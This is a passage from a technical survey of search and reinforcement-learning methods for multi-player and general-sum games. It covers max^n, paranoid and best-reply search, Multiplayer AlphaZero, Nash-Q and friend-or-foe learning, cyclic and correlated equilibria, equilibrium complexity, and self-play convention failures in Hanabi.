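| Paranoid | All of them try to minimise the program's payoff | Alpha-beta | Stop |
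| Best-reply | Only the one with the most damaging move gets to play | Alpha-beta, in a smaller tree | Stop |
| Multi-player UCT | Each tends towards moves with a high average payoff for itself | None | Depends on how visits divide |
| Soft-max^n | Each might choose any outcome it doesn't clearly reject | No alpha-beta | Depends on attitude to risk |
| Prob-max^n | Each is one of several known types, with given probabilities | No alpha-beta | Depends on the probabilities |

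How far ahead a conventional search can look depends on how much it can prune. Schadd and Winands explain in *Best-Reply Search for Multi-Player Games* that max^n can prune a move only if each player's payoff has a minimum and the players' total has a maximum. In an example from Nijssen, the payoffs always add up to 10 and player 1 already has a move worth 5. If another move lets player 2 take at least 6, player 1 can get no more than 4 from it, so the search can prune it. When players can gain together, the maximum total is often too high for this to help. Nijssen also cites a proof by Richard Korf that, even in games with a fixed total, the average saving disappears as the search gets deeper.

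#### Paranoid search

Paranoid search treats all the other players as one enemy, so a position's value to one side is again the negative of its value to the other. Sturtevant and Korf (2000), in *On Pruning Techniques for Multi-Player Games*, tested it in Sergeant Major, a three-player card game. Paranoid search examined a third as many positions as their best pruning method for max^n, and adding estimated bounds on the scores cut that number by another factor of 12.

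If paranoid search reaches the end of the game, it returns a payoff that the program can guarantee whatever the other players do. In a two-player game this payoff is the security level, and paranoid search is what AlphaZero already does. Paranoid search would stop in both versions of A's game.

With more players the guarantee is often worthless, because few players can do well against all the others combined. Schadd and Winands cite an analysis of Rolit, a version of Othello for several players. On a small board with three players, the first two to move can't guarantee themselves any points against a coalition, and the third can guarantee only one. A paranoid program that searched this game to the end as the first player would give every move the same score, so it couldn't tell good moves from bad ones. Searching deeper can therefore make a paranoid program play worse.

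#### Best-reply search

Schadd and Winands proposed best-reply search as a less pessimistic compromise. After each of the program's moves, the search considers every opponent's possible moves, picks the single most damaging one and makes the other opponents pass, so the program's next turn comes sooner in the tree.

Suppose each of four players has 30 possible moves per turn and the search covers two full rounds. A search without pruning examines about 660 billion final positions. In the best case, paranoid search examines about 730 million and best-reply search about 9,000.

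The tree contains positions that could never occur, because players can't usually pass. Schadd and Winands say that this rules the method out for trick-taking card games, where skipping a turn would leave players with different numbers of cards. The search can also miss a reply that would help the program, and the value it returns is neither an equilibrium payoff nor a guaranteed payoff. In a two-player game nobody passes, so the search becomes ordinary minimax and again selects stopping as A's move.

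In *Improving Best-Reply Search*, Esser, Gras and colleagues tried to avoid the impossible positions. Their version lets the other opponents move, but it picks those moves with simple rules about the game instead of considering them all. Nijssen reports that this version beat the original best-reply search in four-player chess, but the original was still better in Billabong, a racing game.

### Averaging payoffs in MCTS

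Extending MCTS to several players takes only a small change. Each simulation returns a list of payoffs, one for each player, and the search adds the i-th payoff to the total for each move that player i made. When it is player i's turn in the tree, the search compares player i's average payoffs for the available moves. In a 2008 talk, *Multi-Player UCT*, Sturtevant showed that if this search runs for long enough, it computes an equilibrium in which players may choose at random between equally good moves.

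In one of Sturtevant's examples, player 2 chooses between the payoffs (2, 4, 4) and (6, 4, 0), and gets 4 either way. Max^n has to pick one, while UCT visits both about equally and returns their average, (4, 4, 2). Player 1's alternative is worth 3 to player 1, so with UCT player 1 chooses the move that averages 4. But player 2 may not choose at random. If player 2 always picks (2, 4, 4), player 1 gets 2 and would have done better with the alternative.

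AlphaZero's selection rule, PUCT, would divide the visits differently. When two moves have the same average value, PUCT visits them roughly in proportion to their priors. In the game with the tie, suppose the network gives B's first option a prior of 0.4. Continuing then averages about 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for A, more than the 1 A gets by stopping, so A continues. But in a match B plays the move with the most visits, the second option, and A gets 0. Training does little to fix this, because B gains nothing by changing and the network learns to copy the proportions from the search.

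Nijssen compared three of these assumptions in four board games, first in conventional search and then in MCTS. The table shows the percentage of games each version won when the three played each other with five seconds per move. Each row covers about 1,050 games for each type of search.

| Game | Max^n | Paranoid | Best-reply | Max^n in MCTS | Paranoid in MCTS | Best-reply in MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
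| Chinese Checkers, 3 players | 1.4 | 21.6 | 76.9 | 62.1 | 10.8 | 27.0 |
| Focus, 3 players | 3.8 | 27.3 | 69.0 | 48.7 | 19.6 | 31.7 |
| Rolit, 3 players | 6.3 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 63.2 | 20.4 | 16.4 |
| Blokus, 4 players | 8.6 | 23.5 | 68.0 | 33.6 | 34.3 | 32.0 |

Max^n was by far the worst of the three methods in conventional search and the best in MCTS, except in Blokus, where all three performed equally well. Nijssen's explanation is that paranoid and best-reply search owe much of their strength to pruning, which MCTS doesn't use, so max^n does better there because its assumption about opponents is more realistic. AlphaZero's search doesn't prune either, so adapting it to use max^n wouldn't give up this advantage.

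The result depends on having enough simulations. When Nijssen removed two enhancements from MCTS, MCTS ran only about 240 simulations per move in three-player Focus, and max^n became the weakest of the three. In three-player Chinese Checkers, best-reply search without MCTS won 82% of its games against MCTS with max^n at a quarter of a second per move, but only 32% at five seconds.

Only one side can win these games, and Nijssen divides one point among the winners, so the payoffs always have the same total. The tests therefore show how the methods perform with extra players, but they provide little evidence about games in which players can gain together.

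The MCTS programs in *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas, 2021) have a simpler option, which is to search only their own moves and let the other players move at random. This may be enough for what players call "multiplayer solitaire", board games in which the players hardly affect one another.

### Not knowing what the others want

All the searches described so far assume that the program knows the other players' payoffs. The rules of a game give the score, but players may value the same score differently. One player might take risks to finish first while another is happy with second place.

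Sturtevant and Bowling (2006), in *Robust Game Play Against Unknown Opponents*, measured how much this matters in Spades, a card game in which players bid on how many tricks they will take. A player scores 10 points per trick bid for making the bid and loses the same amount for missing it. Extra tricks earn a point each, but every tenth one loses the player 100 points. They used a three-player version with all cards face up and seven cards per hand, so their programs could search every hand to the end. Any bad decisions therefore came from wrong assumptions about the other players, not from inaccurate values.

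An experiment compared two kinds of max^n player. One tried to avoid extra tricks, which is the better plan under these rules, and the other took as many tricks as possible. When each knew the other's aim, the player avoiding extra tricks won 75% of games. When each assumed that everyone shared its own aim, that player won only 44%. The better plan lost because this assumption was wrong, and a program makes the same assumption when it uses its own evaluation for every player.

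MCTS does not solve this problem. In Sturtevant's tests of UCT in Spades, the corresponding figures were 67% and 43%. But UCT won at least 92% of its games against each max^n and paranoid program in Chinese Checkers, a race that every player is trying to win.

#### Soft-max^n

Sturtevant and Bowling's solution, soft-max^n, passes a set of possible outcomes up the tree instead of a single list of payoffs. At each turn, it drops a move only if every outcome in another move's set is better for the player choosing than every outcome in the dropped move's set. It keeps the outcomes of all remaining moves. In Spades, for example, the search can rank making a bid above missing it for every player, and treat all other differences as ties.

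In the game with the tie, the set for continuing is {(3, 2), (0, 2)}. A can now see the risk, but still needs a rule for comparing it with a certain payoff of 1. Under a cautious rule, A stops. If A compares averages instead, it continues, because the average payoff from continuing is 1.5. Sturtevant and Bowling used averages in their tests, but noted that there is no reason to think all the outcomes in a set are equally likely.

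The sets provably include the payoffs of every equilibrium in which no player randomises, though they may also include other payoffs. They can grow very large in games with many different outcomes.

#### Prob-max^n

Prob-max^n, by Sturtevant, Zinkevich and Bowling, replaces the set with probabilities. The designer lists several types of player, each with its own payoffs, and gives the probability of each type. The search treats each type as usually picking its best move but occasionally moving at random. It then calculates the probability of each move and uses these probabilities to average the payoffs for every type.

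Suppose A thinks B is either indifferent or spiteful. An indifferent B is equally likely to choose (3, 2) or (0, 2), while a spiteful B always chooses (0, 2). If B is spiteful with probability w and never makes random mistakes, continuing is worth 1.5 × (1 − w) to A. A should continue if w is below one third.

The table shows how often the Spades player that avoids extra tricks won against four kinds of max^n opponent. The first two columns give the opponent's aim and the aim it assumes the other players have.

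| Opponent's aim | Assumes others want to | Max^n, wrong model | Soft-max^n | Prob-max^n | Max^n, correct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take tricks | Avoid extras | 53.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Take tricks | Take tricks | 44.0% | 53.5% | 59.8% | 59.0% |
| Avoid extras | Take tricks | 50.0% | 54.8% | 62.7% | 62.8% |
| Avoid extras | Avoid extras | 37.2% | 46.0% | 53.0% | 50.0% |

Both methods did better than a wrong model in every row, and prob-max^n came close to a correct model or beat it. It can win more than half its games against the last opponent because that opponent is wrong about how prob-max^n will predict its moves. When one player models another, the result also depends on what the second player believes about the first.

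Sturtevant and colleagues also let prob-max^n update its probabilities during play. It identified most opponents correctly, including 99% of those that took as many tricks as possible, but it did not win significantly more games. They suspect it was already playing too well against these opponents for learning to help much. They had also chosen opponents that closely matched the types on their list. Human players are unlikely to match any list that closely, and an alternative is to learn models from human games.

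### Multiplayer AlphaZero

None of these programs learned by self-play with a neural network. Petosa and Balch (2019), in *Multiplayer AlphaZero*, combined the list of payoffs with AlphaZero's training loop. They made four changes:

1. The search goes through all the players in turn instead of alternating between two.
2. A finished game returns a list of results, z, with one entry per player. If the first of three players wins, the list is (1, −1, −1), and a tie gives (0, 0, 0).
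3. The network's value output is a list, v, with an estimate for each player.
4. During backup, the search uses each player's own entry instead of changing a sign.

The policy output stays the same, and the loss averages the squared errors over the n players:

L = (1/n) Σ_i (z_i − v_i)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a

For example, if the network predicts (0.2, −0.4, −0.1) and the first player wins, the squared errors are 0.64, 0.36 and 0.81, and the first term is their mean, 0.60. The search is the MCTS version of max^n, using the network's estimates instead of random playouts.

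In Petosa and Balch's games, the three players' payoffs do not have a constant total. They add up to −1 when one player wins and 0 when the game is tied, so two players who are about to lose share an interest in stopping the third. Suppose player 3 is threatening to complete a line, but players 1 and 2 both move first. Player 1 can ignore the threat and leave player 2 to block it. A search can represent this if it keeps a separate payoff for each player, but not if it uses a single number whose sign changes from turn to turn.

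"Multiplayer AlphaZero" tests the method on two small three-player games. Tic-Tac-Mo is noughts and crosses on a three-by-five board, and Connect 3x3 is Connect Four on the usual board. In both, three in a row wins. The program for each game trained for about 18 hours on a desktop computer, using 50 simulations per move.

One copy of the program then played against two ordinary MCTS players, with six games per setting to cover every seating order. In Tic-Tac-Mo, it never lost and did about as well with 50 simulations as MCTS did with at least 3,000. In Connect 3x3, it tied with or beat its opponents at every setting. Petosa and Balch also replaced the program with an MCTS player that ran the same 50 simulations. That player did worse than the program at every Tic-Tac-Mo setting and all but one Connect 3x3 setting.

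Finally, four graduate students each played six games of each kind against two copies of the program, which now used 500 simulations per move.

| Game | Student won | Tie | A copy of the program won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-Tac-Mo | 0 | 10 | 14 |
| Connect 3x3 | 5 | 0 | 19 |

These results overstate the program's advantage because it had two of the three seats. A student who played as well as the program would win about a third of the games that had a winner. In Tic-Tac-Mo, such a student would have about a 0.3% chance of winning none of 14, so the program probably was stronger. In Connect 3x3, the students won 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 42%, which includes one third. Petosa and Balch conclude that the program did not master this game.

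The tests show that AlphaZero's training can produce a competent player using a list of values, but not how much the list contributes, because they included no version with a paranoid search or a single value for comparison. The two copies that faced each student also came from the same training run and had learned the same habits, including how to break ties, so the results don't show how one copy would do against two players it hadn't trained with.

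Tic-Tac-Mo is small enough to solve exactly. Each of its 15 squares is empty or holds one of three marks, so there are at most about a billion boards. A researcher could solve the game with max^n under several tie-breaking rules, then check which equilibrium, if any, a trained program had learned and whether a second training run produced the same one.

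## Simultaneous moves and repeated play: why one value per state is not enough

In a turn-based tree, a position can have several equilibrium values only if some player is indifferent between two moves. When players choose at the same time, a position can have several equilibrium values even without such a tie. This is a problem for search because a backup requires exactly one value per player for each state.

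### Three values for one position

The usual example is a game called the battle of the sexes. Two players want to spend the evening together, but player 1 would rather go to a concert and player 2 would rather see a film. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice.

| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Film** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both going to the concert is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the film. In a third equilibrium, each player picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time. Player 2 then expects the same payoff from the concert (2/3 × 1) as from the film (1/3 × 2), and the same holds for player 1 with the roles reversed. The players choose different events five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3.

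Now suppose that player 1 moves once before this game and can either end it with a payoff of 1.5 or continue.

| Equilibrium assumed | Value of continuing to player 1 | Player 1's best decision |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose the concert | 2 | Continue |
| Both choose the film | 1 | Take 1.5 |
| Both choose at random | 2/3 | Take 1.5 |

More search can't settle this, because every number in the table is exact. The three equilibria also don't depend on a coincidence in the payoffs, since all three remain when the payoffs change slightly. The gap between the values can be much larger. In Daskalakis's version of the game, with payoffs of 5 and 1, the three equilibria are worth 5, 1 and 5/6 to one player and 1, 5 and 5/6 to the other.

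Making the simulated players move in turn does not avoid the question, because the order the programmer chooses then determines the equilibrium. If player 1 moves first in the search, player 1 picks the concert, player 2 follows, and continuing is worth 2. If player 2 moves first, continuing is worth 1.

Some game theorists would say that continuing is right, by an argument called forward induction. A player who gives up 1.5 must be hoping for 2, so player 2 should infer that player 1 is heading for the concert. But this argument depends on how the players reached the position, and a backup computes the position's value before evaluating the move that led to it.

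### From minimax-Q to Nash-Q

Most work on this problem uses Markov games, also called stochastic games. In each state, every player chooses an action. The joint action a, which lists one action per player, determines the players' rewards and the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a joint action to player i is

Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V_i(s′)

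where R_i is the immediate reward and T gives the probability of each next state. The Q-values in a state form a payoff table, known as the stage game. To continue the backup, an algorithm has to turn that table into one value V_i(s) for each player.

For two-player zero-sum games, Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used the minimax value of the table:

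V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σ_a π(a) Q(s, a, o)

Here π is the player's probability distribution over its own actions a, and o is the opponent's action. A linear program finds the largest v for which some π guarantees at least v against every o. The resulting algorithm is called minimax-Q.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a football game played on a 4×5 grid, in which both players move at once. An attacker who always makes the same move in a given position can be blocked forever, so good play has to be random. He trained two players with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, which is designed to find the single best action without taking the opponent's choice into account. He then froze each player and trained a challenger to beat it, as Timbers and colleagues later did in larger games. The minimax-Q players won 35% and 37.5% of their games against the challengers, short of the 50%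 that perfect play would guarantee. The Q-learning players won none, although one of them had won 76% of its games against a hand-written program, more than either minimax-Q player.

Minimax-Q is sound because errors shrink with each backup. If the values of the next states are wrong by at most e, the Q-values are wrong by at most γe, and so is the minimax value of the table. With γ = 0.9 and known rules, 44 rounds of backups remove 99% of the error. Littman recalls in *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* that he could not prove convergence when he wrote the original paper, and later found the conditions for it with Csaba Szepesvári. He also learned that Lloyd Shapley had proved a similar result in 1953 for Markov games with known rules.

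In general-sum games, the obvious replacement for the minimax value is the payoff from a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Hu and Wellman, 2003) uses this idea in an algorithm called Nash-Q. Each learner keeps a Q-table for every player, computes an equilibrium of the stage game and backs up the equilibrium payoffs.

The argument about shrinking errors no longer works. Suppose the algorithm always picks the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the battle of the sexes, both meeting places give a total of 3. If the estimate of player 2's payoff from the concert rises by 0.01, the algorithm picks the concert, and if it falls by 0.01, the film. An error of 0.01 can therefore change player 1's value from 2 to 1.

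Nash-Q provably converges if one of two conditions holds throughout training. Either every stage game has a joint action that gives all players their highest payoff, or every stage game has a saddle point, meaning an equilibrium in which no player would be worse off if the others changed their policies. The battle of the sexes meets neither condition, because the players prefer different outcomes and, in each equilibrium, a change by one player can hurt the other.

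Hu and Wellman's experiments suggest that the conditions are stricter than necessary. They tested Nash-Q on two small grid games whose stage games violated the conditions. It converged every time in the game with one set of equilibrium Q-values but sometimes failed in the game with three sets. The number of equilibria may matter more in practice than the formal conditions, though two games are little evidence.

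Littman (2001), in *Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games*, recast the two conditions as two separate update rules. The designer chooses one of them by declaring the other player a friend or a foe:

- Friend: V₁(s) = the highest Q₁(s, a) for any joint action a
- Foe: V₁(s) = the minimax value of Q₁ in state s

Both rules use only the player's own payoffs, and with either one the errors shrink as they do in minimax-Q. But the values they converge to may be far from the payoffs the players actually get. In the battle of the sexes, the friend rule gives player 1 a value of 2, to be reached by choosing the concert. If player 2 also uses the friend rule, player 2 chooses the film and both get 0. Player 1 would have turned down an alternative worth 1.5 to play this game, because 1.5 is less than 2. Under the foe rule, player 1 chooses the concert with probability 1/3, which guarantees an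 average payoff of 2/3 whatever player 2 does. Player 1 then takes the 1.5 instead of playing, which is safe but gives up a payoff of 2 if player 2 would have chosen the concert.

### What the algorithms were for

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the unclear goal of the algorithms in this line of work was a deeper problem than their weak convergence results. A minimax policy comes with a guarantee, so a player has a reason to use it. A Nash equilibrium policy is a good choice only if the other players use their parts of the same equilibrium. If there are several equilibria, the players need an "oracle" to tell them which one to play, and Shoham and colleagues asked why players with an oracle would need to learn to coordinate. They also questioned why an equilibrium of each stage game should matter to players in a longer game.

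In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006), the three separated five goals that they thought researchers had been mixing up:

1. Computing an equilibrium or some other property of a game.
2. Describing how people or animals learn.
3. Finding learning rules that are in equilibrium with each other.
4. Designing a team of agents that one designer controls.
5. Designing one agent that earns a high reward among agents it doesn't control.

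In a two-player zero-sum game, a designer can pursue the first and fifth goals together because an equilibrium policy also guarantees the value of the game. In general-sum games, an algorithm can achieve the first goal and fail at the fifth. For the fifth goal, Shoham and colleagues proposed that an agent should play almost optimally against a chosen class of opponents, get at least its security level against everyone else, and do well against copies of itself. These criteria don't require convergence to an equilibrium.

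Littman came to share some of these doubts. In his retrospective he wrote that it is "not really clear that the general sum setting can be meaningfully solved".

### A game that makes value iteration cycle

Even when a game has only one stationary equilibrium, meaning one in which the players' choices depend only on the current state, ordinary backups can fail to find it. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman showed this in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* by constructing such a game.

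The game has two states. Player 1 chooses in state 1 and player 2 in state 2. "Keep" keeps the game in the same state, and "send" moves it to the other state. The discount factor is 3/4. The table gives the rewards to players 1 and 2.

| State | Who chooses | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 3 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send. But then player 1 prefers to keep, which makes player 2 prefer to keep, and player 1 then prefers to send again. So no fixed pair of choices is an equilibrium. In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

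The players have to randomise even though they take turns and can see everything. If the game had a last move, they could work backward from it and would never need to randomise, but this game goes on forever.

At the equilibrium, keeping and sending are both worth 4 to player 1 in state 1, and both are worth 4 to player 2 in state 2. Each player is therefore willing to randomise, but these Q-values don't determine the probabilities. The other Q-values don't determine them either. If player 1's reward for sending rises from 0 to 0.25, and player 1's reward when player 2 keeps rises from 3 to 3.25, every Q-value at equilibrium stays the same, but player 2 now has to send half the time instead of five times in twelve. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that for every game of this type there is another with the same Q-values and a different equilibrium.

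An algorithm could tell these two games apart if it also stored the state values, since state 2 is worth 16/3 to player 1 in the original game and 5 in the altered one. Zinkevich and colleagues mentioned this possibility but knew of no algorithm that used it. AlphaZero's network does store move probabilities, but nothing in its search moves player 2's probabilities towards 5/12, because both moves are worth the same to player 2.

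Value iteration, which repeatedly applies the backup to every state, does not converge in this game. If all values start at 0 and the player in control always takes the action with the higher Q-value, the choices eventually repeat every five rounds. Zinkevich and colleagues propose accepting the whole cycle as the answer. The players go through its policies in the reverse of the order in which the algorithm found them, then start again.

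| Step | Player 1 in state 1 | Player 2 in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep |
| 3 | Keep | Send |
| 4 | Send | Send |
| 5 | Send | Keep |

This is a cyclic equilibrium, because neither player can gain by departing from the list at any step. Both players also do better in the long run than under the stationary equilibrium. Player 1 averages 1.8 per move instead of about 1.2, and player 2 averages 1.2 instead of about 1.1.

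Cycles were common in random games. When players took turns, value iteration reached a cycle of at most 100 steps in 99.99% of games (counting a fixed policy as a cycle of length one). Other games had simultaneous moves, with ten states and three actions per player. In 26% of these, none of the eight update rules tested found a stationary equilibrium, but one of the rules reached a cyclic equilibrium in about 99% of all the simultaneous-move games.

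A state in such a game has a different value at each step of the cycle. A value network can represent these values only if its input includes the current step, and the players need a shared clock to stay on the same step.

### How hard equilibria are to compute

A linear program finds an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum table in polynomial time. For a general-sum table, the same task is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, for the same kind of reason that every game has a Nash equilibrium. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving them. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) describes finding an equilibrium as "as close to NP-complete as it could possibly be". It can't strictly be NP-complete, because NP consists of yes-or-no questions and the answer to "Does an equilibrium exist?" is always yes.

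Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou first proved that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four players. Others extended the result to three players, and *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) extended it to two. Accepting an approximate answer helps only a little. According to *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, the problem remains PPAD-complete if the permitted error shrinks in inverse proportion to some power of the payoff table's size. For a fixed error ε, *Setting and equilibria* (Farina, 2024) describes a faster method. There is always an approximate equilibrium in which each player uses only about log(n)/ε² of their n actions, so a program can try every set of that size. The running time still grows faster than any polynomial in n.

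These results concern the worst case as tables grow. A stage game in Littman's football has five actions per player, and a computer can list all its equilibria almost instantly. When stage games are this small, choosing an equilibrium is a bigger problem than computing one.

*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that finding an approximate stationary equilibrium of a Markov game, one that holds from every state, is also PPAD-complete. Adding states therefore does not put the problem in a harder complexity class.

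### Correlated equilibrium and its signal

Players can avoid some of these difficulties if they share a signal. In the battle of the sexes, they could watch the same coin toss and go to the concert on heads and the film on tails. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, because the other player will follow it. Each averages 1.5, more than twice as much as in the random equilibrium. If each tossed a separate coin, they would meet only half the time and average 0.75.

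In general, a mediator draws a joint action from a publicly known distribution μ and tells each player only that player's part. The mediator can't force anyone to obey. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying after hearing the recommendation. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by deciding, before hearing it, to play some fixed action instead:

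Σ_a μ(a) u_i(a) ≥ Σ_a μ(a) u_i(a_i′, a_−i) for every player i and action a_i′

Here u_i is player i's payoff and a_−i is the other players' part of the joint action. Every Nash equilibrium meets both conditions, with the players choosing independently. The conditions are linear in μ, so linear programming can find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the table.

This makes equilibria easier to compute but no easier to choose between. If the coin comes up heads with probability w, player 1 averages 1 + w and player 2 averages 2 − w. Player 1's average can now be anything from 1 to 2, and player 1 should take the outside option of 1.5 only if that average is lower.

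Greenwald and Hall's CE-Q algorithm backs up the payoffs of a correlated equilibrium and has several rules for choosing one. Maximising the total payoff doesn't narrow the choice here, since the total is 3 for every w. Maximising the lower of the two payoffs selects the fair coin. However, CE-Q's update also cycles in Zinkevich and colleagues' two-state game, where only one player acts in each state and so there are no simultaneous moves to correlate.

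*The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) uses turn-taking in a similar way to show that a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium of a Markov game is hard to find. When only one player acts in each state, such an equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so it is just as hard to compute. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem remains hard when one player controls the transitions between states and both players affect the rewards. The players' actions can then be correlated in equilibrium, so turn-taking was not the cause of the hardness.

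If the policy may depend on more than the current state, the problem becomes tractable.

| Target | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum table | Polynomial |
| Nash equilibrium of a two-player general-sum table | PPAD-complete |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium of a table | Polynomial |
| Coarse correlated equilibrium of a Markov game, policy depends only on the state | PPAD-complete |
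| The same, policy also depends on the step number | Polynomial |
| The same, policy depends on the history | Polynomial |

When the rules are known, an algorithm can find a policy that depends on the step number by working backward from a distant final step. Learning such a policy from experience is harder. Earlier methods estimated a value for every joint action, and ten players with five actions each have almost ten million joint actions. *V-Learning* (2021) avoids this by having each player learn separately, using only its own actions and rewards. The amount of experience needed then depends on the largest number of actions any one player has, here five. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) gives a similar algorithm that needs on the order of H⁶SA/ε² episodes, where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states, A the number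 of actions and ε the permitted error. The number of episodes therefore grows fourfold when the permitted error is halved and 64-fold when the episode length is doubled.

V-learning produces policies that depend on the history of play. SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues, produces policies that depend only on the state and the step number, and its complexity is also polynomial.

All these methods need the signal when the players use their policies. With V-learning, the players can train without communicating, but someone has to send them all the same random seed before they play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes the same requirement for the policies that depend on the step number. Sharing a seed is easy if one company runs all the agents, but a program that plays with strangers has no such seed. Shoham and colleagues saw no reason to expect that the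 signal an algorithm assumed would be available in a real situation.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. If the players take a coarse correlated equilibrium and each randomises independently, without the shared signal but with the same overall frequencies, the result is a Nash equilibrium. In other games this is not guaranteed, though the approach can still work well. Farina notes that a superhuman program for multiplayer poker relied on it.

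### When the history changes the value

A repeated game has only one state, since the players face the same payoff table in every round. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a policy that depends only on the state must therefore cooperate with the same probability every round, and the only equilibrium in such policies is for both players to always defect.

Policies that depend on the history allow other outcomes. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever, a policy known as grim trigger. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for cooperation, 1 each for defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects), a player who cooperates forever gets 3/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good whenever γ is 1/2 or more. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting is worth 14.

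The same state is then worth 30 if nobody has defected and 10 if someone has. A value network that takes only the state as input outputs the same value for both histories. After training on equal numbers of each, it would predict 20, which is wrong for both.

The folk theorem shows that a repeated game can have many equilibrium values. If a pattern of joint actions gives each player a higher average payoff than the lowest the others could hold them to, some Nash equilibrium of the endlessly repeated game gives the players those averages, provided γ is close enough to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who always defects gets at least 1 per round, and the other can hold them to exactly 1, so any achievable pair of averages qualifies if both are above 1. Mutual cooperation qualifies, with 3 each, and so does a pattern in which player 2 always cooperates and player 1 defects every second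 round, with averages of 4 for player 1 and 1.5 for player 2. Player 2 keeps cooperating because player 1 would otherwise defect forever.

In a two-player zero-sum game, the theorem implies that every equilibrium of the repeated game has the same average value per round as the game played once. Neither player will accept less than the minimax value, and if one player got more, the other would get less. A program therefore loses nothing by ignoring earlier rounds.

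The theorem also requires that the players don't know which round is the last. If they know that the prisoner's dilemma will end after 100 rounds, both defect in round 100. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. A designer who trains on games of fixed length may therefore unintentionally remove the cooperative equilibria.

Learning methods can also rule out cooperation. Shoham and colleagues point out that a no-regret learner must end up defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting would always have earned more against the moves the opponent made. That comparison treats the opponent's moves as fixed, even though the opponent's later moves may depend on what the learner does.

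To represent policies like grim trigger, a designer can add the previous round's moves to the state. The network can then give one value after mutual cooperation and another after a defection. But constant defection is still an equilibrium of the enlarged game, so the same state can have different values depending on which equilibrium the players have learned. With γ = 0.9, the state "both cooperated last round" can be worth either 30 or 10.

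## Self-play when interests partly agree

When players do better by matching each other's choices, self-play can settle on a convention that works with copies of the program and fails with everyone else. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, show this in a very small game:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

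Suppose a program begins training with a slight preference for a. Its copy has the same preference, so a is the best response, and training strengthens the preference until both copies always play a and get 1. Another program starts with a slight preference for b, ends up always playing b and also gets 1. If the two programs meet, both get 0. The average score over many pairs of separately trained programs is about 0.5, although every program scored a perfect 1 in training.

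Once a program has learned a, it strictly prefers a, and more training only strengthens that preference. This problem therefore differs from the tie-breaking problem in turn-based games.

MacQueen and Wright call the possible loss a policy's vulnerability. Let s be the policies that the players learned together, and let S′ contain the policies that new players might use instead. Player i's vulnerability is

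u_i(s) − min over s′ in S′ of u_i(s_i, s′)

A policy's vulnerability is its payoff in training minus its worst payoff with new players. In the game above, it is 1 − 0 = 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, an exact equilibrium policy has zero vulnerability.

### Conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards except their own. The cards have five colours and five ranks, and the players try to build a stack of each colour in rank order, for at most 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can hint by pointing out all the cards of one colour or rank in a partner's hand. Hints are limited, so good players give them extra meanings, such as "play your newest card". A program that trains with itself can invent its own meanings.

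Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tested how well conventions invented in self-play work between agents trained separately. They trained SAD, the strongest self-play method for Hanabi at the time, and three variants of it 12 times each, with different random seeds and network designs. They then paired the resulting agents and had each pair play 10,000 games.

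| Training method | Average score with itself | Average score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an auxiliary task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores in the first column are almost identical, so a designer could not have told the four methods apart from those scores alone. In one mismatched pair of SAD agents, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent that gave it and "play your second card" to the agent that received it. The auxiliary task, which trains the network to predict whether each of its cards is playable, helps because it encourages agents to rely on the literal meaning of hints.

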